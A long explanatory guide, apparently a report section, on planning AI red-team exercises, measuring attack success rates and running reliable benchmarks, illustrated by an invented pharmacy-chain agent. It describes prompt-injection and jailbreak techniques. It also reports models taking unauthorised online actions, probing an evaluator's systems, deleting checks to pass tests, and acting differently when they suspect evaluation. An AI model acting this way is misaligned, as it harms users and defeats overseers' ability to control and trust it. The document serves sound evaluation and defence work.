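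Evaluators sometimes want the internet connection open because a realistic test may need it. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When the connection is open, evaluators have to rely heavily on live monitoring.

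The choice of monitor matters too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A monitor that checked the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives voluntary advice on preventing and handling such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. It is mainly for organisations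 that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The table combines the ten practices with details from the National Law Review's summary.

| Stage | Practices | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Gives the agent only the access its task needs, blocks all network addresses except those on a list, and holds drills |
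| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Defines each agent's boundary, plants decoys that reveal an escape, and keeps the logs out of the agent's reach |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserves the model and its logs, stops the run automatically and pauses similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Replays the incident against the repaired controls before restarting |
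| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warns anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meets legal reporting duties and shares what it can |

Two of the recommendations belong in the plan from the start. Operators should red-team the containment before they rely on it, using AI systems for this only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. They should also start a run only if senior leaders accept the level of risk, The Vanguard USA reports. The pharmacy chain doesn't need decoys and a crisis drill for six people to test a chatbot by hand, but it does need some of these controls if the chatbot can issue refunds or if the red team's own software runs unattended overnight.

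The practices centre on the "SI control incident", the agencies' term for an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits. "Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker directed. If a red-teamer hides a command in an email and the chain's agent obeys it, the result isn't a control incident, even if the agent sends a real customer's records to a stranger. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company criticises this gap, as well as the document's focus on AI developers when outside organisations suffer much of the damage. He has an interest in the matter because he sells security services, but he is right about the definition. A red-team plan has to cover both uninstructed actions and those directed by an attacker, since planting commands is a standard way to attack an agent.

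NIST may deal with the gap elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance on incident response. NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to the same article.

### Rules, stopping conditions and findings

The rules of conduct should list the systems that testers and their software may attack, and put everything else off limits. They should also protect the testers, because an outsider who extracts a stranger's prescription from the chatbot may have broken its terms of use and possibly the law, and a tester who worries about this will stop early. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability for red teams.

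A plan needs separate conditions for ending the exercise and for interrupting it. The exercise can end when the time runs out, but it must stop at once if an attack reaches a real person or an outside system, or if the logs fail. Someone with the authority to stop it must be awake the whole time it runs, which can be hard to arrange because runs can be long. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

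Testers need to report a working attack on a live product without waiting for the final report, so they should have the name and telephone number of someone to contact. The full transcripts should go only to the people who will fix the flaws, while managers deciding whether to release the system can use a version without the attack instructions. The plan should also specify when testers may publish their findings, because other people will copy an attack once they read about it.

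### An example plan for a customer-service agent

Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its chatbot with an agent that can look up orders, change delivery addresses and refund up to $40. All the details below are invented.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether an outsider can see another customer's prescription, redirect a delivery or obtain a refund that isn't due. Find out whether an honest customer can receive dangerous advice about a dose. |
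| Threat model | A thief with ten stolen logins, a script and a month to spare, who wants prescriptions to sell. A dishonest customer with one account and no technical skill, who wants refunds. For the dosage objective there is no attacker, only a hurried customer who can't spell. |
| System and version | Agent release 4.2. The supplier freezes the model, instructions, filter and tools on 1 March. The team attacks a copy that holds 2,000 invented customers. |
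| Access | In week 1, testers see what a customer sees and have ten test logins. In week 2, they can also read the agent's instructions and switch off the filter. |
| Team | Two security testers from an outside firm, one pharmacist and four customers, two of whom speak little English. An AI model writes variants of attacks that work. Nobody on the team built the agent or gains from an early launch. |
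| Time and budget | Ten working days for the three specialists and one day for each customer, or 272 hours in all. The specialists spend every fifth day on open-ended search. The computing budget is $2,000. |
| Rules of conduct | Attack only the test copy. Refunds and deliveries go to dummy accounts. Use no real customer data and send no messages to outsiders. The chain waives its terms of use and won't sue testers who follow these rules. |
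| Check before the start | An engineer from another department tries to reach the internet and the live database from the test copy. The operations director signs the plan only if both attempts fail. |
| Stopping conditions | The exercise ends after day 10. It stops immediately if the agent or the attack software contacts an unlisted address, if a real customer's data appears, or if logging fails. The duty engineer can cut the connection at any hour, and repeats the check above before a restart. |
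| Findings | The duty engineer hears within an hour of any attack that might work on the live chatbot. The security lead and chief pharmacist receive all transcripts, and the supplier receives those that concern its model. The board gets a summary without working attacks. The chain warns any affected outsider the same day. Testers may publish 90 days after the final report. |

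## Running the exercise and measuring success

Once the operations director has signed the plan, the testers attack the pharmacy chain's new agent in cycles. They first use the agent as a customer would and note what it refuses, which tools it calls and what text it reads. Suppose one tester notices that it reads the delivery notes customers attach to their orders. She forms a testable hypothesis that the agent will follow an instruction hidden in a delivery note and issue a refund that isn't due. She tries this on the test copy while software records the whole exchange, including the tool calls, the account, and the agent's version and settings. A person or a program then grades the attempt against the success rule in the plan.

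Whatever the grade, the tester varies the attack, preferably one thing at a time. If the refund goes through with a note in English but not with one in Spanish, the supplier has a clue to the cause. Finally, a colleague tries to confirm the result by repeating the attack in fresh sessions, perhaps 20 times, and checks the dummy account for the refund instead of trusting the agent's description of what it did. Confirmation is tedious, but findings from automated tools especially need it. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes a three-minute run in which an automated tester reported 26 findings, of which five were real attacks.

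The attacks fall into a few broad classes. A tester can disguise a forbidden request as fiction or a game, lead up to it over several messages, or put it into another language or a code. She can also imitate text that the model tends to rely on, such as its developer's instructions or its own reasoning. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a delivery note.

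The wording of testers' instructions affects what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five instruction sheets from real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions that named different risks in more or less detail, and gave every version to the same AI attacker. Across about 20,800 usable attacks on five models, 21.7% succeeded when the sheet included examples and 14.4% when it didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the sheet defined the harm (15.1%) than when it didn't (18.7%). With only five original sheets, some other difference between them could explain both gaps, and people may respond to the instructions differently from an AI attacker. The evidence on the choice of risk is firmer because the researchers varied it deliberately. That choice shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much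 as the choice of target model (1.31).

### People and automated attackers

Most of the cycle can run without a person. One AI model writes the attacks, another grades them, and the first revises whatever failed.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attempts on Crucible, a free site where people try to trick language models into giving up a secret. The data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8.

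That gap of 22 percentage points probably overstates what automation adds. Users chose their own method, and those who can write a script are likely to be more skilled than the average visitor. The first rule for sorting sessions also labelled any with over 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so the comparison is partly between people who persisted and people who gave up. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones, but that comparison is skewed too, since few people would write a script for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes.

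The two methods also tend to find different failures. In one automated session on Crucible, 613 attempts failed before a small change of wording extracted the secret. Few people would have kept going that long. On another challenge, someone working by hand succeeded on the twelfth try by turning the request into a guessing game.

Automated attacks can be very cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system for attacking AI agents that spent an average of no more than $0.10 on generation per successful attack. The system covered more combinations of risk and strategy as it generated more samples. Prize money in the two public competitions described below averaged roughly $3 and $5 per successful attack. None of these figures includes the cost of the staff who built the systems or checked the results, and each project defined success differently.

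An automated attacker's methods can become less varied as it improves. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other in three runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. By the end, the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but its attacks on any one goal had kept only about 62% of their original variety. The experiment was small, with 26 test goals, and variety increased early on in two of the runs. The success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of variety, so an automated exercise should also count how many distinct ideas worked.

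Both Mulla and colleagues and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) favour combining people and software, as the pharmacy chain plans to do. To compare the two, the chain has to use the same definition of success for both. In a competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human attackers succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the automated attacks only needed the agent to complete the attacker's task.

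### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of successes, under a stated scoring rule, divided by the number of single attempts, whole conversations or goals the attacker tried. The choice of unit can change the rate greatly. The table gives different rates from the same data for Crucible and the two competitions.

| Exercise | Share of attempts that succeeded | The same data counted another way |
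|---|---|---|
| Crucible, 2024–2025 | 2.0% | Users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried |
| Agent competition, 2025 | About 3.4% | 12.7% of sessions; 100% of target behaviours |
| Agent competition, 2026 | 3.2% | 12.8% of the attacks that competitors submitted for judging; 13 of 13 models |

Persistence explains much of the difference. Suppose each attempt to get an undue refund from the pharmacy's agent has a 2% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

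1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The chain could truthfully report a success rate of 2% per attempt or 87% per 100 attempts for the same agent.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the error can go either way. Suppose the 2% is an average over 100 different goals, and attempts always succeed at two of them and never at the other 98. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has still reached only two, so the rate is still 2%. If pᵢ is the chance that one attempt at goal i succeeds, the expected rate after k independent attempts per goal is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all the goals. Putting the average chance into the formula instead overestimates the rate whenever the chances differ between goals. But attackers also learn from their failures, so a skilled person's hundredth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. The chain can also interfere with repeated attempts by locking an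 account after ten suspicious messages.

The rate depends on other choices besides the number of attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of the red team, its instructions and the model's access to tools can significantly change the outcome.

### Old and new attacks on the same agent

A study by CAISI, NIST's testing centre, illustrates how much the attacker's effort matters. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent works on an ordinary task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace and comes across data that contains a planted instruction. If the agent carries out the instruction, the attacker has hijacked it. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's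 existing attacks.

The centre and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, to make sure that they didn't work only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack hijacked the agent 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The agent was the same throughout, so a buyer who saw only the 11% figure would have badly overestimated its security.

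The centre also tested the effect of repeated attempts, using five planted tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. It was lower presumably because some tasks were much harder than others. For example, the rate would be 80% if four tasks always succeeded within 25 attempts and the fifth never did.

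An average like this also mixes trivial harms with serious ones. Attacks that made the agent download and run a malicious program often worked, while attempts at mass file theft rarely worked but would do great damage. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task's success rate as well as the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so these percentages don't describe current agents.

### The public competitions

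*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public red-teaming competition that the company Gray Swan AI launched in March 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, competing for a share of $171,800. The organisers hid the models' names. An AI grader judged submissions first, and government experts could settle appeals.

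Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them got an agent to break its rules. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct chat attacks. Every model failed repeatedly across all the target behaviours, and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One try per behaviour produced violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten tries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had kept only strong attacks that had already worked on at least one model. But the attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

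*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. This time, nearly every scenario required the agent to carry out the attack and hide it from its user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the second competition and about 3.4% in the first. Comparing these rates doesn't show how much safer agents became, because the models, the scenarios and the success rule all changed. Neither rate predicts how often real attacks will succeed. In the second competition, attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their planted text, which few real attackers could do.

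Comparing models within one competition is safer but still imperfect, because competitors chose which model to attack and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between that number and the success rate. Testing after the competition also gave some support to the ranking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

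### When two rates measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must validly measure its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

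Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that its new attack method succeeded 89% of the time and an established one 31%. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the established method generated only one. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 independent responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older Llama model 160 plain requests, using no attack method, 50 times each with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the study that the requests came from, the best of 17 specialised attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, under a different grader. Much of the apparent power of those methods may therefore come from repetition.

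The second condition often fails because some of the goals are not clearly harmful. The same set of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

For a valid comparison, testers have to define success, say what range of goals the sample represents, and fix the attacker's access and number of attempts. They also have to check the grader on each system separately. If the pharmacy chain wants to know whether a new filter has made its agent safer, it should use the same goals and the same number of attempts before and after. It should also try new attacks, since the supplier may have built the filter specifically to block the old ones, and give the testers equal time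 to adapt to each version.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a test is informative if it distinguishes unsafe agents from acceptably safe ones, which a high success rate alone doesn't show. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe agent 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it would break the safe agent 85% of the time, its failure reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.5. The chain can roughly gauge how well its campaign discriminates by running it against the agent with the filter off. If the attacks fail even then, their failure with the filter on is no evidence that the filter works.

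### Checking the grader

The best way to grade a result is often to check a simple fact, such as whether the refund reached the dummy account. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the 2026 competition, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. But deciding whether advice about a dose is dangerous takes judgement, and people can't read 100,000 replies, so testers commonly use an AI model to grade them.

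AI graders can be poor at judging whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared them with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average and exaggerated attackers' success. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer graders gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same model. Errors also vary by type of grader. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a purpose-built classifier flagged too many replies, while general language models missed many real successes and could be fooled by a refusal sentence placed before harmful content. An automated attacker that uses a grader's scores to improve may simply learn to fool the grader.

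False positives matter most when the true success rate is low. Suppose the chain's testers make 1,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed. The grader flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures.

| | Grader says success | Grader says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Really failed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The grader is right about 95% of the time. Only 2% of the attempts succeeded, but the reported success rate is 6.7%, more than three times as high. If half the attempts had succeeded, the reported rate would have been 47.5% with the same grader, which is close enough to the true 50% for most purposes.

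*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction. If c is the share of real successes that the grader catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then

true rate ≈ (reported rate − f) / (c − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction is accurate only if the estimates of c and f are. The formula would give 0.8% if f were really 6%, and 3.1% if it were 4%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/(c − f)². When a grader performs close to chance, c and f are almost equal and the correction is useless.

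People estimate c and f by labelling a sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdict. For *SARSteer* (2025), annotators labelled 500 replies without knowing which model produced them. The AI grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies, or 14%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones.

Published error rates need careful reading. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, which is 10 errors out of all 270 responses that two experts checked. Its other figures imply that only about 76 of those responses were actually safe, so f was about 13%. The experts also disagreed on some responses. Their agreement score was 0.692, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so human labels need a written success rule too.

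A grader's overall accuracy isn't enough for comparing two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems succeed half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. NIST's testing centre still considers how to validate AI graders an open question in AI measurement, as Keller and colleagues wrote on its blog.

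When the rate is low, the pharmacy chain can avoid much of this difficulty by having people read all 67 flagged attempts to pick out the 18 real successes. They should also read a random 300 of the other 933. If they find no missed successes there, the chain can be fairly confident that the grader missed no more than about 1% of the 933, or nine attempts.

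## Running automated benchmarks so that the results can be trusted

An automated benchmark's score depends on about as many choices as an attack success rate does, even though no attacker is involved. Suppose the pharmacy chain writes 500 harder questions about medicines, and its new agent gets 80% of them right. That score could rise or fall if the chain reworded the instructions, let the agent reason for longer or let it search the web. It would probably change a little even if the chain reran the same test.

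NIST's draft AI 800-2 deals with these choices. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside tester. Comments closed on 31 March 2026 and NIST has not published a final version, so the details may still change.

### From an objective to a qualified claim

The draft has three stages. In the first, evaluators set an objective and choose benchmarks to match. Smith reports that the objective should state how the organisation will use the result and which "construct" (underlying ability or property) it wants to measure. The chain might write that it is deciding whether the agent can answer questions about over-the-counter medicines without a pharmacist, and that the construct is the accuracy of the agent's advice on doses and interactions. If it wrote only "medical knowledge", it would have no basis for rejecting a surgeons'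 exam as a benchmark.

Evaluators then document whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy for it. A pharmacists' licensing exam would be a proxy, because it gives the agent four answers to choose from and customers don't. The chain could still use the exam to reject weak products cheaply, but a high score wouldn't show whether the agent can work without a pharmacist.

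In the second stage, evaluators design a protocol, run the test and debug it. The protocol covers everything from prompt wording to scoring method. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the protocol's design principles as comparability, external validity (whether results hold in real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict. If the chain gives three suppliers' agents the same short prompt, the results are easy to compare, but one agent may need longer instructions to do its best.

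Longer reasoning also tends to raise both scores and costs. A spending limit makes the comparison fairer. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of capping what an agent reads and writes at 500,000 weighted tokens, or fragments of text. The draft treats internet access as an especially important setting because a model may look up the answers.

Debugging matters because a fault in the test can look like a fault in the model. If the chain's scoring program looks for "500 mg", it may mark "half a gram" wrong. Reading a few dozen answers, particularly the failures, would reveal this before the chain paid for a full run.

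In the third stage, analysis and reporting, evaluators quantify the uncertainty, share the details of the test and qualify their claims. The draft recommends that they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and it lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. For example, evaluators could report that release 4.2 answered 80% of 500 English questions correctly with no web access, but claiming that the agent is safe for customers would go well beyond that evidence.

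### The margin around 80%

Suppose the chain treats its 500 questions as a random sample from all the questions of this kind that it might have asked. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 percentage points, so the chain would report 80%, give or take 3.5.

Benchmark questions often come in groups, though. The chain might have written five questions about each of 100 medicines, and an agent that knows nothing about one medicine will probably get several of its five questions wrong. If groups have m questions and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

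1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

when ρ is 0.5. The margin grows by the square root of 3, to about 6 points. The 500 questions then carry only as much information as 167 independent ones, and the chain would learn more by asking one question about each of 500 medicines.

Comparing two agents takes another step. Say a rival gets 84% on the same questions, and ignore the grouping for simplicity. If the chain treated the results as two separate tests, the margin on the 4-point difference would be about 4.8 points, and it couldn't tell the agents apart. But both agents answered the same questions. If only the rival was right on 40 of them and only the chain's agent was right on 20, the margin on the difference is

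1.96 × √(60 − 20²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.030,

or 3 points, so the rival is probably better at this kind of question. The chain can do this calculation only if it has kept the result for every question, which is one practical reason to share more than an average.

None of these margins covers the settings the chain held fixed. According to the draft, differences in prompt format or test conditions may shift the results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't capture. The chain has to try several wordings to find out how much the wording matters.

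### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The 3.5-point margin applies to generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions like these. Benchmark accuracy, which is performance on this fixed set of 500 questions, needs a different margin. Keller and colleagues make this distinction in AI 800-3.

Suppose the agent always gets 300 of the 500 questions right and gets each of the other 200 right half the time, so its expected score is 80%. The only uncertainty in its benchmark accuracy comes from chance variation on those 200 questions, which averages out over repeated runs. Its generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the chain might have drawn an easier or harder set of questions, and repeating the same questions doesn't remove that uncertainty.

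| Runs of each question | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 2.1 points |

After five runs, the chain could estimate the agent's performance quite precisely on this test, but less precisely on another. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer would usually want the generalised figure, since customers will ask questions that aren't in the chain's test.

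Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Roughly, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d. In a simple version, the chance p of a correct answer follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

An agent with an ability of 1.4 would have about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 35% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method is called "mixed" because it estimates some quantities, such as each model's ability, as fixed numbers and treats others, such as the questions' difficulties, as random draws from a distribution.

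The researchers tested a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from plain averages, with narrower margins of error.

It also showed differences that an average hides. The models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. A developer could look for what makes certain table questions hard, but would have less to look for in the logic failures, which were more erratic.

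On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers' ratings were poor.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. The GLMM offers some ways to check them, but small evaluators may reasonably prefer plain averages with several runs per question. Results from both methods generalise only to similar questions.

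### The international network's version

Members of the international network of AI institutes met industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network's full best-practice document followed in July.

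The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science follows the first two stages of AI 800-2 and adds detail on using existing benchmarks. For example, it warns that the same model may perform differently depending on which company hosts it, because of how each company compresses or configures it. The evaluator should therefore run a few questions first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. The Network also describes preregistration as best practice, which here means approving the planned experiments and a draft report before anyone tests the model.

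The document has a narrower scope than NIST's draft. It leaves out the interpretation of results, although it calls for confidence intervals, so an evaluator still needs the third stage of AI 800-2. It excludes tests of AI agents because they raise further questions, such as how to design the software around the model and configure the closed environment it runs in. For those, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides. It also excludes red-teaming, even when automated, without giving a specific reason. The reason is probably practical, since the network expects automated evaluations to be among the first that new evaluators run.

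The exclusion of agents makes the network's advice less useful to the chain. Most of the advice would apply to a test of 500 questions about medicines, but it does not cover everything the chain needs to test whether its agent issues the right refund.

### Questions the model has seen before

If a model's training data included the test questions, the model may have memorized the answers. Its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle new questions. This problem is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out because developers train models on much of the public internet.

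One defence is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters included in the benchmark's files. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on those files. A model that can't reproduce it may still have been trained on the questions, because someone may have copied them to another website without the string.

Keeping the test data secret is a stronger defence. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can contribute either a model to test or a dataset with a task. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores on a leaderboard, with measures of uncertainty. Organisations that contribute data learn how leading models perform on their task without releasing the data.

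AITE began with three tests, each of which combines text with images. The details come from NIST's *AITE Overview*.

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curating variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

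The programme is still very small. It started with results from one example model, while NIST aims for hundreds of tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, so a good score on genome images would give the pharmacy chain no information about its agent.

When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders can't check the answer key. Researchers at Princeton University were able to find grading mistakes in τ-bench, a public customer-service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident when they had been right. A standard could reasonably call for both a published sample of questions and a score on a larger private set written in the same way. If an agent got 90% on the public sample and 70% on the private set, and both sets were large enough for the gap to exceed the margin of error, evaluators would have reason to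 suspect contamination.

Models can also obtain answers during the test. The network lists searching the web, finding a solution file left in the test environment, and deleting checks that would have failed. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The institute counts cheating attempts with an automated monitor, but treats the totals as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. A standard can require evaluators to disable internet access unless the task needs it, and to search the transcripts for shortcuts before publishing a score.

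### Getting the model's full ability

Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, while poor elicitation tends to make it look worse. Elicitation, which AI 800-2 calls performance optimisation, is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training.

How much elicitation is appropriate, and whether to test with or without safeguards, depends on the objective. A government testing whether a model could help design a weapon should try much harder to draw out the model's capabilities than a company testing what its customers will experience.

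The danger of trying many prompts is that one will do well by luck. The network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes to tune the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five questions, which the evaluator uses to see how the model behaves.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings.
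- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

If the pharmacy chain followed these percentages and kept 125 of its 500 questions for the final score, the margin of error on a score of 80% would double to 7 points, even before allowing for groups. With 100 questions for tuning and 400 for the final score, the margin would be 3.9 points. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so the second split would be consistent with its advice. If the questions come in groups, each group should stay in one set, or the chain will have tuned the agent on near-copies of questions in the final test.

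Nobody can tell whether an evaluator has found the best possible prompt, so a standard can't require that, but it can require a record of the settings tried, the settings discarded and the reasons, as the network already recommends. The standard would be more useful if it also required the score at two or three levels of effort. If doubling the reasoning budget raises the score from 60% to 75%, the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit, and the report should present 75% as a lower bound.

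### When the model suspects a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. This matters if the model then behaves differently. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several signs that people are losing ways to oversee AI systems.

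Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

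OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. It tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, its coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. The tests matched real cases only approximately. Still, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful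 for ranking models even though it did not accurately predict how often they would fail.

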